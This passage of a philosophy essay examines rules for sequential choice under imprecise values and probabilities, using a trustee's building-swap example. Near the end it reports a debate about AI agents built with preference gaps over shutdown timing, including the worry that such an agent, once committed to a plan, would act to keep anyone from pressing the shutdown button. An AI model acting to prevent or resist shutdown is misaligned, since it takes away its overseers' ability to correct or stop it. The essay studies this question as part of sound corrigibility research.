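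Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance with an example about two jobs. The first offers $160,000 and 35 days' holiday. The second offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone for whom each extra dollar is always worth the same, and likewise each extra day of holiday, could reasonably prefer the first job, even if she doesn't prefer it to either package she might get from the second.

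Lederman remains undecided. He would be more comfortable with Mira's preference for the game if, for any two options, one were always better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, and apparent gaps arose only because it was indeterminate which of these relations held. The game could then be determinately better than what she has, even though neither prize is determinately better. He points out that someone who thinks betterness itself has gaps can't use this explanation. The woman with the bequest is in that position if her rival idealizations are equally good and nothing else settles what is worth pursuing.

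## May an agent's earlier choices bind its later ones?

The woman with the two buildings can refuse both Act A and Act B because her value functions disagree about Act B just as they would if Act A had never come up. An obvious remedy is to let the first refusal count against the second. Elga considers three rules that do this for his two bets, and calls them narrowing, planning and sequence. Each forbids the agent from refusing both bets but lets her refuse Bet B if she hasn't been offered Bet A. He rejects all three, though his reasons are weaker when applied to values than to probabilities.

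### Letting a choice change the values

On the narrowing proposal, an agent's probabilities become more precise when she acts. Suppose her probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%, and she refuses Bet A, which is worth taking at any probability below 60%. She then drops the probabilities below 60%, because refusing was a mistake at those, and is left with 60% to 80%. Bet B is worth taking throughout that range, so she takes it.

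Suppose someone could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. Under narrowing, she would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, and confident of a dry day by putting on the jacket. Elga objects that this person would have changed her opinion about the weather without learning anything about it.

With the buildings, refusing Act A removes every function with w below 0.6 and leaves those from 0.6 to 0.8. All of these favour Act B, which is worth at least 5 on each. If one idealization is correct and the woman doesn't know which, Elga's objection applies as before, because she learns nothing about which is correct by leaving a laboratory alone. But if rival idealizations are equally good and nothing else settles what is worth pursuing, there is no further fact for her to be wrong about. She could then treat narrowing the set as a decision about what to care about,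 which doesn't obviously need new evidence.

She then has a different problem, which is that the order of the offers affects her values:

| First decision | Weights left | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses Act A | 0.6 to 0.8 | Must do Act B |
| Does Act A | 0.1 to 0.6 | May do or refuse Act B |
| Refuses Act B | 0.1 to 0.4 | Must do Act A |
| Does Act B | 0.4 to 0.8 | May do or refuse Act A |

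Her first refusal continues to bind her after the decisions about the buildings. Suppose that a year later she considers a project that scores (−10, 12), which is better than doing nothing if w is above about 0.45. She now has to accept the project if she began by refusing Act A, and reject it if she began by refusing Act B. In either case, she may have refused only because she disliked upheaval that month, so the timing of the offers can determine which values she acts on later.

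The problem is worse if she has only two candidates, with w = 0.1 and w = 0.8. Whether or not she does Act A, she eliminates one of them and has a single value function from then on. She also never makes the swap, because if she does Act A, only the candidate with w = 0.1 remains, and by that value function she should not do Act B.

Mahtani gives another case against narrowing. A bookmaker offers two tickets that each pay $1 if it rains on a certain day, one for 50 cents and the other for 51. The agent buys both on a whim. Then the tickets blow away, the bookmaker cancels the sale, and five minutes later he offers the same bets again. Mahtani thinks a rational agent might now refuse both. Under narrowing, the agent couldn't refuse the 50-cent ticket, because buying the 51-cent one removed every probability of rain below 51%.

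The woman could limit the damage by narrowing her value set only until she has dealt with both buildings. But if she reverses the change a month later, she has hardly changed her values. She would be using her first answer to constrain one later answer, which she can do without changing her values.

### Sally's two situations

On the planning proposal, when the agent refuses Bet A, she also forms a plan to take Bet B, and she follows through unless something unforeseen happens. Her probabilities don't change. On the sequence proposal, she needs no plan. Each refusal is acceptable alone, but refusing both is an irrational series of actions.

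Elga uses one example against both proposals. Sally cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities for rain. In the first situation, she has refused Bet A and now considers Bet B. In the second, Bet B is the only bet she ever considers. Each option, taking Bet B or refusing it, has the same monetary results in both situations. Her beliefs about rain are also the same. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take Bet B in the first situation and leave it optional in the second.

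Planning clearly treats the two situations differently. Elga argues that the sequence proposal does too, because a perfectly rational Sally would have to avoid irrational series of choices as well as irrational individual choices. Once she has refused Bet A, she must take Bet B to avoid the irrational series.

Elga rejects the reply that the situations differ because Sally would be breaking a plan in one of them. If she minds breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, which changes the example. If she doesn't, he thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

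The woman's options have the same scores as Sally's. After refusing Act A, she chooses between (0, 0) and (−10, 15). She would face the same choice if the trust had never owned the laboratory, and her value functions would disagree about it in the same way.

But Sally is spending her own money, while the trustee is acting for the residents. If the trustee refuses both acts, the residents can complain that she passed up the swap, which they couldn't do if the trust had only ever owned the clinic. So the two situations differ in whether she can justify her whole record to the people she serves, and a trustee might well care about that.

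This answer has a drawback. Suppose she refuses Act A and then does Act B to keep her record consistent. At w = 0.1, Act B lowers the result from 0 to −7.5. A resident who cares mostly about illness would rather she stopped at one mistake, and could fairly ask why her consistency should leave his town worse off. Her only defence is that some of her candidates rank the final result first.

### Which premise the replies reject

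Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, separates three requirements that Elga places on any rule for choosing with a range of probabilities:

1. In at least some decisions, the rule must differ from acting on a single precise probability.
2. It must not permit an agent who knows the set-up to refuse both bets.
3. It must treat someone who has refused Bet A and now considers Bet B in the same way as someone who only ever considers Bet B.

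The third is a form of separability. Elga's argument needs it for an easily overlooked step, from permission to refuse each bet to permission to refuse both. That step holds only if refusing the first bet can't affect what the agent may do next. Similarly, a guest who may take either of the last two cakes may not be allowed to take both.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reject the second requirement. They argue that a ban on dominated series of choices does not help an agent decide what to do now, since she can only make the best decision still available. This is convincing when the second offer comes as a surprise, but less so for Elga's agent, who knows about Bet B when she refuses Bet A and could apply the ban then.

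Sarah Moss thinks the second requirement holds only in some cases. According to Mahtani, Moss describes choices with the same structure in which refusing both seems reasonable, because the agent has changed her mind in between. Typical signs of such a change are that a good deal of time has passed and that the decision took psychological effort. Mahtani grants this, but points out that two bets in quick succession on something hardly worth agonizing over show neither sign.

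The buildings case fits Moss's description much better than the bets do. A month passes between the two decisions, and choosing between illness and knowledge might well be agonizing. The woman could refuse Act A because she has come to think that knowledge matters more, then sincerely come to believe the opposite before she considers Act B. This would make her easier to forgive, but the residents would still have lost the swap. If she expected to waver, they could also ask why she didn't take precautions.

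Chandler argues that Elga hasn't given enough support for the second requirement. Nearly everyone accepts that an agent shouldn't choose an option if another on the same menu is better whatever happens, but "take both bets" and "refuse both bets" never appear on the same menu. Chandler adds that the ability to bind oneself in advance may be convenient, but rationality doesn't require it.

Chandler then considers a weaker requirement, which covers only agents who are also certain that they will choose rationally at the second bet, remember what they did at the first, and keep the same probabilities for H. He proves that an agent who always picks the option with the best worst-case expectation satisfies it. Agents who accept any maximal option, or any option that some member of the set endorses, still violate it. His proof uses an agent who thinks she is equally likely to take or refuse the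 second bet, whatever she does about the first. In the buildings case, doing Act A would then be worth (10, −2.5) and refusing it (−5, 7.5). The functions disagree about which is better, so she may refuse. His defence of imprecise probabilities therefore does not cover an agent who acts only on shared verdicts.

Mahtani accepts the second requirement. She asks why people who otherwise bet on a whim would bet consistently when they see both bets coming. She thinks planning and sequence are the right kind of explanation, since a defender can limit them to choices that belong together. For the sequence proposal, those might be choices the agent regards as parts of one larger action. She doesn't answer Elga's objections to either proposal, but she finds his conclusion hard to accept too, because if only people with precise probabilities and stable betting habits are rational, almost everyone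 is irrational in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Looking ahead without looking back

Sud accepts all three requirements and argues that a rule can meet them together. Separability stops the agent from looking back at Bet A when she considers Bet B, but she can still look ahead to Bet B when she considers Bet A.

If she takes Bet A, she will complete a series that is best at some probability in her range, whatever she does next. If she refuses it, she may go on to refuse Bet B, and refusing both is not best at any probability in her range. Sud's rule, *Forward Looking*, requires her to choose an act that belongs to at least one series, starting from now, that is best at some probability in the range. If some acts can lead only to such series, she must choose one of them. Here the rule requires her to take Bet A, after which she may take or refuse Bet B. The rule closely resembles the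 broad precaution principle, which also led the woman to do Act A.

The rule also works in the second version of Levi's bets, where taking both guarantees a loss. The agent refuses the first bet because taking it could lead her to take both, while refusing it carries no such risk.

Sud proves that the rule always works for a finite series of choices, each between two bets on the same proposition. The agent has to know the whole set-up, care only about money and have an interval of probabilities that doesn't change. Each choice has a threshold, a probability at which both options are equally good. The proof uses the last choice whose threshold falls inside the agent's interval. If all the earlier choices suit that threshold probability, they will combine well with either option in the last such choice. When Bet B comes last, the threshold is 40%. Bet A is worth $5 at that probability, so the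 agent must take it.

The proof also works for values if the value set consists of weighted averages of two extremes, with the weight w ranging over an interval, and if scores add up across acts. The weight then replaces the probability. But the order of offers also matters here. Suppose the woman faces nineteen decisions that trade illness against knowledge, and then Act B. Sud's rule requires her to make all nineteen as if w were 0.4. If Act A came last instead, she would have to make them as if w were 0.6. Sud mentions that some people object to this effect of the order of the bets, though he doesn't. The objection is harder to dismiss when the order determines how much illness matters compared with knowledge.

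If she also had value functions that included a third good, such as beauty, a single weight would no longer be enough to describe each function, and the proof wouldn't apply. Sud likewise excludes bets on different propositions.

Sud also discusses an objection involving twins. Annie decides about Bet A, and her twin Anjali decides about Bet B. Anjali assigns the same probabilities as Annie and wants only to maximize Annie's money. Sud's rule covers only an agent's own later choices, so Annie may now refuse Bet A, although the financial results are the same as if she were making both decisions. Sud replies that refusing doesn't seem irrational here, which suggests that it matters who makes the later choice. This is hard to accept for a trust, because if one trustee decides about the laboratory and her successor about the clinic, the residents lose just as much as if one person had decided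 about both.

### Is backward induction enough?

Vasco Grilo endorsed Elga's conclusion in a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter named Michael replied that someone with a range of probabilities can solve the problem by backward induction, without committing herself to anything. She has no chance of refusing both bets if she takes Bet A, but some chance if she refuses it and can't guarantee that she will take Bet B. Taking Bet A sometimes gives a better result than refusing it, and otherwise the results are incomparable. Michael thinks she can ignore the incomparable cases, so she should take Bet A.

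Grilo, writing partly with the AI model Claude, denied that backward induction gives this answer. If the agent would take Bet B whatever she did first, her choice at Bet A is between both bets and Bet B alone. If she would refuse Bet B whatever she did first, her choice is between Bet A alone and nothing. In neither case is one option better at every probability in her range. Taking Bet A is better at every probability only if she would take Bet B after taking Bet A but refuse it after refusing Bet A. Elga's example of Sally is meant to show that rationality can't require such a difference.

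The arithmetic for the buildings supports Grilo. Suppose the woman would do Act B with probability p after doing Act A, and with probability q after refusing it. At w = 0.8, doing Act A is worth 10p − 5 and refusing it is worth 10q, so the functions share a verdict in favour of Act A only if p exceeds q by more than 0.5. If she would decide on Act B by tossing the same coin either way, p and q are equal and there is no shared verdict. Michael's argument therefore depends on ignoring incomparable results. That may be reasonable, but it is a precaution rule added to backward induction.

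Grilo also asked whether a range of probabilities was supposed to make Bet A optional. Michael answered that it does, as long as no other bet is coming, which seems right. When both bets are coming, the agent still has a free choice about Bet B after taking Bet A, which is more freedom than most people with a precise probability would have.

A different example shows the limits of looking ahead. Sud describes a game-show contestant who chooses one of Doors 1 to 3, then one of Doors 4 to 6, and gets what is behind both. The prizes depend on whether some proposition q is true. Written as dollars if q is true and dollars if it is false, Door 1 holds (9, 5), Door 2 holds (5, 10) and Door 3 holds (8, 7). Door 4 holds (4, −4), Door 5 holds (−4, 4) and Door 6 holds (2, 2). The totals are:

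| | Then Door 4 | Then Door 5 | Then Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | (13, 1) | (5, 9) | (11, 7) |
| Door 2 | (9, 6) | (1, 14) | (7, 12) |
| Door 3 | (12, 3) | (4, 11) | (10, 9) |

The contestant has no idea whether q is true, so his range of probabilities for q runs from 0% to 100%. At the second choice, Door 4 is best if q is certainly true, Door 5 is best if q is certainly false, and Door 6 is best if q is 50% likely. He may therefore choose any of the three.

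Every first door now carries a risk, so caution doesn't help him choose. Door 1 followed by Door 5 gives (5, 9), which is worse than the (7, 12) from Doors 2 and 6. Door 2 followed by Door 4 gives (9, 6), which is worse than the (11, 7) from Doors 1 and 6. Door 3 followed by Door 5 gives (4, 11), which is worse than (7, 12).

Looking back would help him a great deal, because once he has chosen Door 1, he only needs to remember what the other doors offered and avoid Door 5. The puzzle also depends on how uncertain he is. If his range of probabilities lay strictly between 25% and 75%, Door 6 would be best throughout, so he would take it whatever he had chosen first, and none of the resulting totals would be dominated.

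### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier are the best-known defenders of resolute choice. As Elga notes, they point to situations in which people who keep their plans do better, by their own standards, than people who don't.

The case of the buildings is a situation of this kind. If the woman adopts and carries out any maximal plan, she never refuses both acts. She also never has to go against a shared verdict, because every part of a maximal plan is also maximal.

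Resolute choice usually requires more than this. In the forum debate about Elga, Michael mentioned Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue him only if the driver can predict that he will pay once they reach town. In town, the rescue is over and paying is a loss, but a resolute hitchhiker pays anyway. The woman only has to take one of two options that her value functions rank differently.

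This difference matters for an objection that Elga finds convincing. Michael Bratman adapted it from J. J. C. Smart, who accused some utilitarians of "rule worship" for following a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. The hitchhiker seems open to a similar charge, since he has a clear reason not to pay, but the woman's value functions don't all favour breaking her plan. According to Mahtani, Bratman has since defended a milder kind of constancy, in which a self-governing agent keeps an intention as long as her view of the reasons for it hasn't changed. On this view, the woman would carry on with her plan if her value set stayed the same from one month to the next.

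*Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities* offers another way to answer Elga, by separating what an agent prefers from what she chooses. Her preferences depend only on consequences, but her behaviour may also depend on parts of the decision tree that she can no longer reach. Sally would then have the same preferences about Bet B in both situations, as Elga insists, but he would need a further argument to show that she must also be free to make the same choices.

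Gustafsson's case against resolute choice in *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on separability and on *rational decomposition*, the assumption that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Planning violates separability, and the sequence proposal violates rational decomposition.

In the buildings case, the two principles together imply that the mistake was refusing Act A, just as they imply that it was giving up the hospital in the case with the legal fees. Their result in the game show is much more awkward. If choosing Door 1 and then Door 5 is irrational, and choosing Door 5 was acceptable on its own, then the mistake was choosing Door 1. Since Gustafsson doesn't let later choices affect the verdict on earlier ones, choosing Door 1 was a mistake even if the contestant goes on to choose Door 6. The same reasoning rules out Doors 2 and 3, so the contestant can't make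 a rational first choice.

Gustafsson can avoid this result by saying that the contestant's attitudes were irrational from the start, since decomposition applies only to agents with rational beliefs and preferences. He argues against gaps in general the same way. Someone more confident that gaps can be rational will conclude instead that one of the principles is false.

For an agent acting on idealized values, separability looks like the weaker of the two. It appeals because it seems she should care about what she can still bring about and forget what she has lost. With a single value function, forgetting does no harm, because the best way to continue never depends on which options she gave up. With a value set, forgetting the swap can leave her with a result that every function ranks below what she gave up in it. If separability is meant to keep her attention on results, it is strange to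 insist on it in this case.

Gustafsson could correctly answer that this supports adopting a plan beforehand but doesn't show that the trustee has a reason to keep it later. When she considers Act B, her value functions require her neither to keep the plan nor to break it, so she can keep it without going against any verdict they share. If she knows this about herself, she can reasonably promise the residents that she will keep it.

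### Two rules that use memory

An agent can get much of the benefit of resolute choice by remembering which options she has turned down. Under the simplest rule of this kind, which Thornley proposed, she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down.

In the case with the legal fees, a woman who has switched to the observatory keeps it. She can't then switch to the soured hospital, because it is worse than the hospital she turned down. The rule works even if she didn't know the second switch was coming, since she only has to remember her past options.

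Whether she may refuse both acts depends on what she counts as an option. If she refuses Act A and counts only what it would have brought by itself, (15, −10), she may also refuse Act B, because the resulting (0, 0) isn't worse than (15, −10) on every function. To prevent this, she has to count everything she could have reached through Act A, including the swap at (5, 5). Since (0, 0) is worse than (5, 5) on every function, she must then do Act B and finish at (−10, 15).

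Even on this wider reading, the rule doesn't prevent a bad first choice. Suppose one lawyer can arrange either the hospital or the observatory, while another can arrange only soured versions of them, (9, −1) or (−1, 9). She hasn't turned anything down when she chooses a lawyer, so the rule permits either one. If she chooses the second, both remaining options are worse than something she could have had from the first, so the rule forbids both.

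Sami Petersen's rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, avoids this by comparing whole plans. At each choice, the agent considers only plans that are maximal from there on. If several qualify, she breaks the tie against any that would complete a plan that was dominated at an earlier choice. ("Tie" here only means that more than one plan qualifies, and the functions may still disagree about them.)

In the case with the legal fees, keeping the hospital dominates switching and then switching back from the start. So if she switches once, she keeps the observatory. In the case with the two acts, she may begin by refusing Act A, because refusing Act A and then doing Act B is a maximal plan. When she considers Act B, doing it and refusing it are both maximal taken alone. But if she refused, she would have refused both acts, a plan that the swap dominated at the start, so she does Act B.

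The rule also keeps her out of the other traps. She never goes to the lawyer with only soured options, since every plan that begins there is dominated. In the generous donor case, she has to give up her ordinary hospital, because switching to the observatory and back would give her a better one, whereas Thornley's rule lets her keep it. On the game show, she may choose any first door and only has to avoid a second door that pairs badly with it.

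These results are instances of a general guarantee, which assumes that the decision tree is finite and she knows it in advance, that it contains no chance events, and that "better" is transitive. A finite set of plans always includes a maximal one, so she can start on a maximal plan. At each later choice, the rest of that plan is still maximal and the whole plan was never dominated earlier, so she always has at least one continuation that passes both tests. Whichever such continuation she takes, the series she completes was not dominated at the start. The proof doesn't assume separability or that she can rank every pair of options.

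Chance events complicate this. In the coin-toss version of the two buildings, for each act, some maximal plan includes refusing it. So if she decides only after the toss, and remembers only which plans were dominated, she may refuse whichever act comes up. To rule this out, she must also choose a particular plan before the toss and keep to it, as a resolute agent would.

The guarantee is also weaker when she doesn't foresee her later options. If she refuses Act A without knowing that Act B will become available, she can't compare the swap with doing nothing. No plan she knows about dominates doing nothing, so she may refuse Act B as well when it comes up.

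## What does following a plan cost such an agent?

If the woman adopts a maximal plan for the two buildings and carries it out, she can no longer end up refusing both acts, so the residents lose their main complaint. But she chose to act on shared verdicts so that she could defend whatever she did to anyone, whichever of her candidate value functions they favoured, and following a plan takes away part of that defence.

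### Robust acts or robust plans

Every function ranks doing both acts above doing neither, 5 to 0. If she converts the laboratory this month as the first half of the swap, she has a shared verdict in favor of the whole swap but not of the conversion alone. Taken alone, Act A scores −5 at w = 0.8, and Act B scores −7.5 at w = 0.1.

She might want to combine default-keeping with a ban on completing dominated plans. In the buildings case she can't, because default-keeping makes her refuse both acts. She has to decide whether her acts or her plans need the support of every function.

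The researchers will want to know why their laboratory is closing. She can tell them that the closure is half of a swap that every serious account of the residents' values ranks above doing nothing, although not every account favours the closure itself. That seems a good enough answer if she is going to complete the swap. The score of −5 describes a future in which she stops after Act A, which won't happen if she keeps to the plan.

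Shared verdicts still don't choose among the three maximal plans, so she has to pick one of them on some other ground.

She also has to decide how much the plan should cover. Suppose the trust has two such pairs of buildings, and she makes a separate plan for each pair. In the first pair she does only Act A, scoring (15, −10), and in the second only Act B, scoring (−10, 15). Each plan is maximal for its own pair, but together they score (5, 5), while doing both acts in both pairs would have scored (10, 10). So her separate plans can still combine into a result that is worse on both scores than one she could have had, which is the problem planning was supposed to solve. She can avoid this by planning the two pairs together, but the problem may return if a third pair turns up later.

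### When the second half may never come

Her answer to the researchers depends on Act B actually following. A new council might block it, or the money might run out. Let q be the probability that Act B falls through after she has done Act A. The plan to do both is then worth

15 − 25w + (1 − q)(25w − 10) = 5 − q(25w − 10)

| Chance that Act B falls through | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
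| 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 40% | 8 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 60% | 9.5 | 3.5 | −1 | −4 |

At w = 0.1, the risk makes the plan better, because that function ranks stopping after Act A above finishing the plan. At w = 0.8, the plan beats doing neither act only while q is below 50%. If her value set extended to w = 1, the limit would be one third. When q is above the limit, doing neither act is maximal again, although no function ranks it first.

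Long plans reach these limits quickly, even when each step is likely to succeed. If Act B needs fourteen separate permits, each with a 95% chance of being granted, it has only about a 49% chance of going ahead. At that probability, there is no longer a shared verdict in favour of starting.

If she can choose the order, she should probably start with Act A. If she starts with Act B, Act A might fall through, and the function with w = 0.1 would rank the plan above doing nothing only if the chance of that were below 40%.

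A better protection is a contract under which neither conversion goes ahead without the other. If the council blocks Act B, nothing happens, so the plan is worth 5(1 − q) on every function, which is better than doing nothing unless the block is certain. The contract also turns two acts into one, which every function ranks above leaving the buildings alone, so the conflict between robust acts and robust plans disappears. However, the functions do not all rank signing the contract above following the plan without it. Those with w below 0.6 score the unprotected plan higher, because getting stuck halfway is a smaller loss, or even a gain, on those functions. She may still sign the contract, and it is the only version of the plan she could defend to everyone at every stage.

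### Remembering and computing

When Act B comes up, a free picker needs to know only which options are available, while a planner also needs to know what she did about Act A. If she has left the trust by then, her successor needs to know what she did.

The number of possible histories doubles with each yes-or-no choice, so twenty choices give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Huntley and Troffaes point out that a decision tree with at least n choices along every path has at least 2ⁿ plans, and often far more, because a plan must also specify what the agent would do after each chance event.

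Their version of backward induction, which keeps every maximal continuation and discards the rest, can greatly reduce the number of plans an agent must compare at once. In their example, an oil prospector can drill at a cost of 7 units, for a return of 0, 12 or 27. For 1 more unit, he can first run a test with three possible results. He has ten plans: two without the test, and eight ways of responding to it. After either of the two better results, drilling is the only maximal option. After the worst result, drilling and not drilling are both maximal, so only two of the eight test plans survive. He never has to compare more than three plans at once, and in the final comparison drilling without the test beats the two surviving test plans.

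The saving depends on having something to discard. Huntley and Troffaes warn that storing all the surviving plans can be a burden, and that too few plans drop out if the probabilities are very imprecise. With values it can be as bad as possible. Suppose twenty projects score (1, −1), (2, −2), (4, −4) and so on, doubling each time, and the scores add up. Each of the million or so sequences then has a different total, and no total beats another on every function in her set. The method discards nothing. (She could also have chosen at random without doing any harm, but that is little use to someone who doesn't yet know what the totals look like.)

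The thousand pairs of buildings are much easier, although they allow 4¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. A plan is dominated if it leaves any pair untouched or, as the example with two pairs showed, if it includes only Act A in one pair and only Act B in another. In every remaining plan, she does the same single act in every pair where she doesn't do both. These plans have just 2,001 different totals. To stay on one of them, she only has to do at least one act in each pair and remember which act, if either, she has done alone in any pair.

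If she needs only one maximal plan, she can save computation by picking a function from her set and planning for it alone. No plan can beat the result on every function, because none beats it on the one she picked.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, builds a method on this shortcut. It is for people whose way of judging gambles departs from expected utility, and who may therefore disagree with their own later selves. It has three steps:

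1. Choose several sets of weights for the possible events. For each set, use ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest weighted payoff. All these plans are undominated.
2. Cut every branch that none of these plans uses.
3. Work backwards through what is left. At each choice, consider only continuations that belong to one of the plans from step 1, and take the one that the agent likes best by the standard she really uses at that point.

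The initial plan is always undominated. An agent with a set of value functions could put the weights on those functions instead of on events, though Jaffray doesn't discuss this. Step 1 then gives Act A alone when w is 0.1, both acts when w is 0.5, and Act B alone when w is 0.8. Step 2 removes the branch on which she refuses both acts.

The agent could then choose freely in the pruned tree, which Jaffray calls *justifiable choice*. This prevents her from paying to get back to where she started and from paying to avoid information, but she can still end up with a dominated plan if there are chance events. In the coin-toss version of the buildings, each refusal belongs to some undominated plan, so the pruning removes neither and she may still always refuse.

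Step 3 avoids this only if the later selves cooperate, and Jaffray thinks it unrealistic to expect them to cooperate without limit. In *Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities*, also by Jaffray, each later self may veto any plan that is worse for it than the best listed plan still open to it by more than a fixed tolerance. The first self then chooses among the plans that nobody has vetoed, though there may be none.

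This is a real danger for a trust. Suppose the woman's successor will decide about the clinic and judges everything by the function with w = 0.1. After Act A, he scores stopping at 12.5 and going on at 5. If stopping is also on the list of plans, he vetoes the swap unless he will accept a loss of 7.5 points. The woman could list only the swap, so that he has nothing better to compare it with, but his consent would then mean very little.

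### Options that nobody foresaw

The agent can plan only for choices she knows about, however well she computes. Petersen, whose *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, has also studied how far the rule against completing dominated plans restricts agents who find more choices at what looked like the end of the decision tree.

The agent keeps all the freedom she had if the new choices lead only to outcomes she already knew about, but new outcomes can take some of it away. Suppose she turned down the hospital for the observatory, thinking that this was her last choice. If someone then offers her a soured version of the hospital, the rule makes her keep the observatory.

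Petersen proves a limit on this effect for trees without chance events. If all outcomes are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes, the best outcome in each class always remains permissible when it is available. However many surprises the agent meets, she may choose freely between at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

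This bound doesn't carry over to value sets because it requires comparability to be transitive, and with several value functions it usually isn't. For example, every function ranks both the hospital and the observatory above burning the money, yet the hospital and the observatory form a gap. These three outcomes therefore can't be sorted into the classes the bound requires.

Another of Petersen's results does apply. The agent remains free to choose among options that have gaps between them, provided that no outcome she could ever face dominates any of them. But this protects very little for a value set, because the hospital loses its protection as soon as a slightly larger hospital is possible, and one nearly always is.

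Petersen also argues that when an unaware agent takes a wrong turn, the fault lies in her ignorance and not in her gaps, since an agent with complete preferences would go wrong in the same kinds of case. This is true if she takes the hospital and learns too late that the observatory came with a second gift, because an agent with a single value function could make the same mistake. But in the case of the buildings, her gaps do make ignorance more harmful. If she doesn't know that Act B is coming, she may refuse Act A and later refuse Act B as well. An agent with any one function from her set would never refuse both, even with no foresight, because every weight favours at least one of the two acts on its own.

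### Does picking a plan settle her values?

If she foresees all thousand pairs of buildings and plans to do both acts in every pair, an observer could predict everything she does by assuming that she has a single value function with w = 0.5. If she does only Act A throughout, assuming w = 0.3 predicts her behavior just as well. She adopted a value set to avoid choosing between candidate value functions, but following either plan makes her behave as if she had chosen one.

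Wentworth pressed this point against Petersen in an online discussion about artificial intelligence. Thornley had proposed building AI agents with gaps between outcomes in which people shut them down at different times, in the hope that they wouldn't use resources to hasten or delay shutdown. Petersen meant the rule to show that agents with gaps can avoid dominated plans. The worry was that agents following it might do so by gradually filling the gaps, which the participants call *trammelling*. Petersen had argued that this doesn't happen when the agent has beliefs about the whole tree, because it follows only plans that were permissible at the outset.

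Wentworth thinks this just moves the trammelling to the first moment. The agent somehow picks a plan when it starts running, and from then on it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If the plan leads to an outcome in which nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent will make sure that nobody does, even though other plans were also permissible. The plan has the same effect as the contract he proposed for David and John in *Why Not Subagents?*.

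Petersen replied by distinguishing what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it does choose. An agent offered a hospital, a sweetened hospital and an observatory might take the observatory without preferring it to the sweetened hospital, and might take the sweetened hospital if it faced the same options again. Petersen thinks what an agent may choose at the outset matters because it shows which outcomes the agent doesn't mind exchanging for one another. The agent then has no reason to give anything up to make one of those outcomes more likely. But Petersen agreed that this isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and that Thornley's proposal relies on further requirements.

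Wentworth and Petersen then came closer to addressing the same question. Wentworth said he cares about how the agent behaves, specifically whether it refuses to sacrifice anything to make the button more or less likely to be pressed. Petersen saw no sign that the rule would prevent the agent from refusing, but had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both the rule and Thornley's other requirements.

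Another participant in effect raised the case of the generous donor, in which Petersen's rule makes the agent give up the ordinary hospital. Petersen answered that the agent may still end up with either the observatory or the larger hospital. That is correct, but the agent must still make the first move across the gap. This suits the woman, who wants the larger hospital, but it is a serious problem for someone who gave a machine gaps precisely so that it would never push itself from one side to the other. How serious a drawback planning has therefore depends partly on what the gaps are for.

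Thornley responds to the worry about shutdown by arguing that trammelling only turns gaps into preferences and never reverses a preference the agent already has. If resisting shutdown uses up resources, he argues, the agent already prefers not to resist. One critic replied that resisting might sometimes use no resources. The point that trammelling never reverses an existing preference also holds for value sets, since a maximal plan never goes against a shared verdict.

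Wentworth seems to be right about how an agent behaves while it carries out a plan. Petersen is right that the agent hasn't thereby acquired new values, and an unforeseen option can reveal the difference. Suppose the woman has done both acts in all thousand pairs, for a total of (5000, 5000), and is then unexpectedly offered a project that scores (−10, 20). Her choices so far are consistent with any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and the project has positive value at all of those weights. If she had narrowed her value set to that range, she would have to accept. But she may refuse, because the project is worth −7 at w = 0.1 and nothing she knowingly passed up dominates (5000, 5000).

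But if she had known about the project from the start, she could have accepted it and left one clinic unconverted, for a total of (5000, 5005). Refusing the project and doing both acts everywhere would then have been a dominated plan, because every function in her set ranks (5000, 5005) above (5000, 5000). As she foresees more of her future, she has to make more of her choices consistent with each other, and she gets less use from having several value functions.

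Two papers from 2025 bear on the dispute, although neither responds to it. An outsider may find it hard to tell from someone's choices whether she has gaps in her preferences. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025) find that testing whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard once the preference may be incomplete. A ranking reconstructed from choices may also record two options as equally good when the agent can't compare them. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, uses incomplete preferences to explain several habits that psychologists usually treat as anomalies. One is "coherent arbitrariness", in which people choose a first valuation more or less arbitrarily and then keep later ones consistent with it. The woman with the thousand pairs would look much the same, because her first few choices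 could have gone either way and the rest follow from them.

She can put off settling her values by making shorter plans, for example one for each pair of buildings. She can then favour medicine in one town and research in another, as her candidate value functions allow. But each time she does only Act A in one pair and only Act B in another, she gives up 5 points on every function compared with doing both acts in both pairs.

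## Would a single merged value function or a worst-case rule do better?

Planning works around the gaps in the woman's ranking. She could instead try to remove them, either by merging her value functions into one or by judging each option by the lowest score any of them gives it. Both methods let her compare any two options and stop her from refusing Act A and then Act B.

### One function in place of many

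Her weights on knowledge run from 0.1 to 0.8. If she acts on the middle value, 0.45, Act A is worth 3.75 and Act B is worth 1.25, so she does both. Any other single weight would also make her do at least one.

Elga discusses the same idea for probabilities, which he calls the *midpoint rule*. He objects that it brings back the precision that people adopt imprecise probabilities to avoid. Someone whose probability for H runs from 10% to 80% would have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If her evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45. Lennertz (2022) similarly asks, about any rule that makes a person always act on one probability function from her set, in what sense that function is not simply her precise state of belief.

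The objection carries over to values. At a weight of 0.45, the woman must accept a project that scores (−9, 11.1) and reject one that scores (−9, 10.9), though nothing in her candidate idealizations supports drawing the line there. If one idealization is correct and she doesn't know which, she can partly answer the objection by weighting each function by her confidence in it. But if the idealizations are equally good and none is correct, the weight isn't an estimate of anything.

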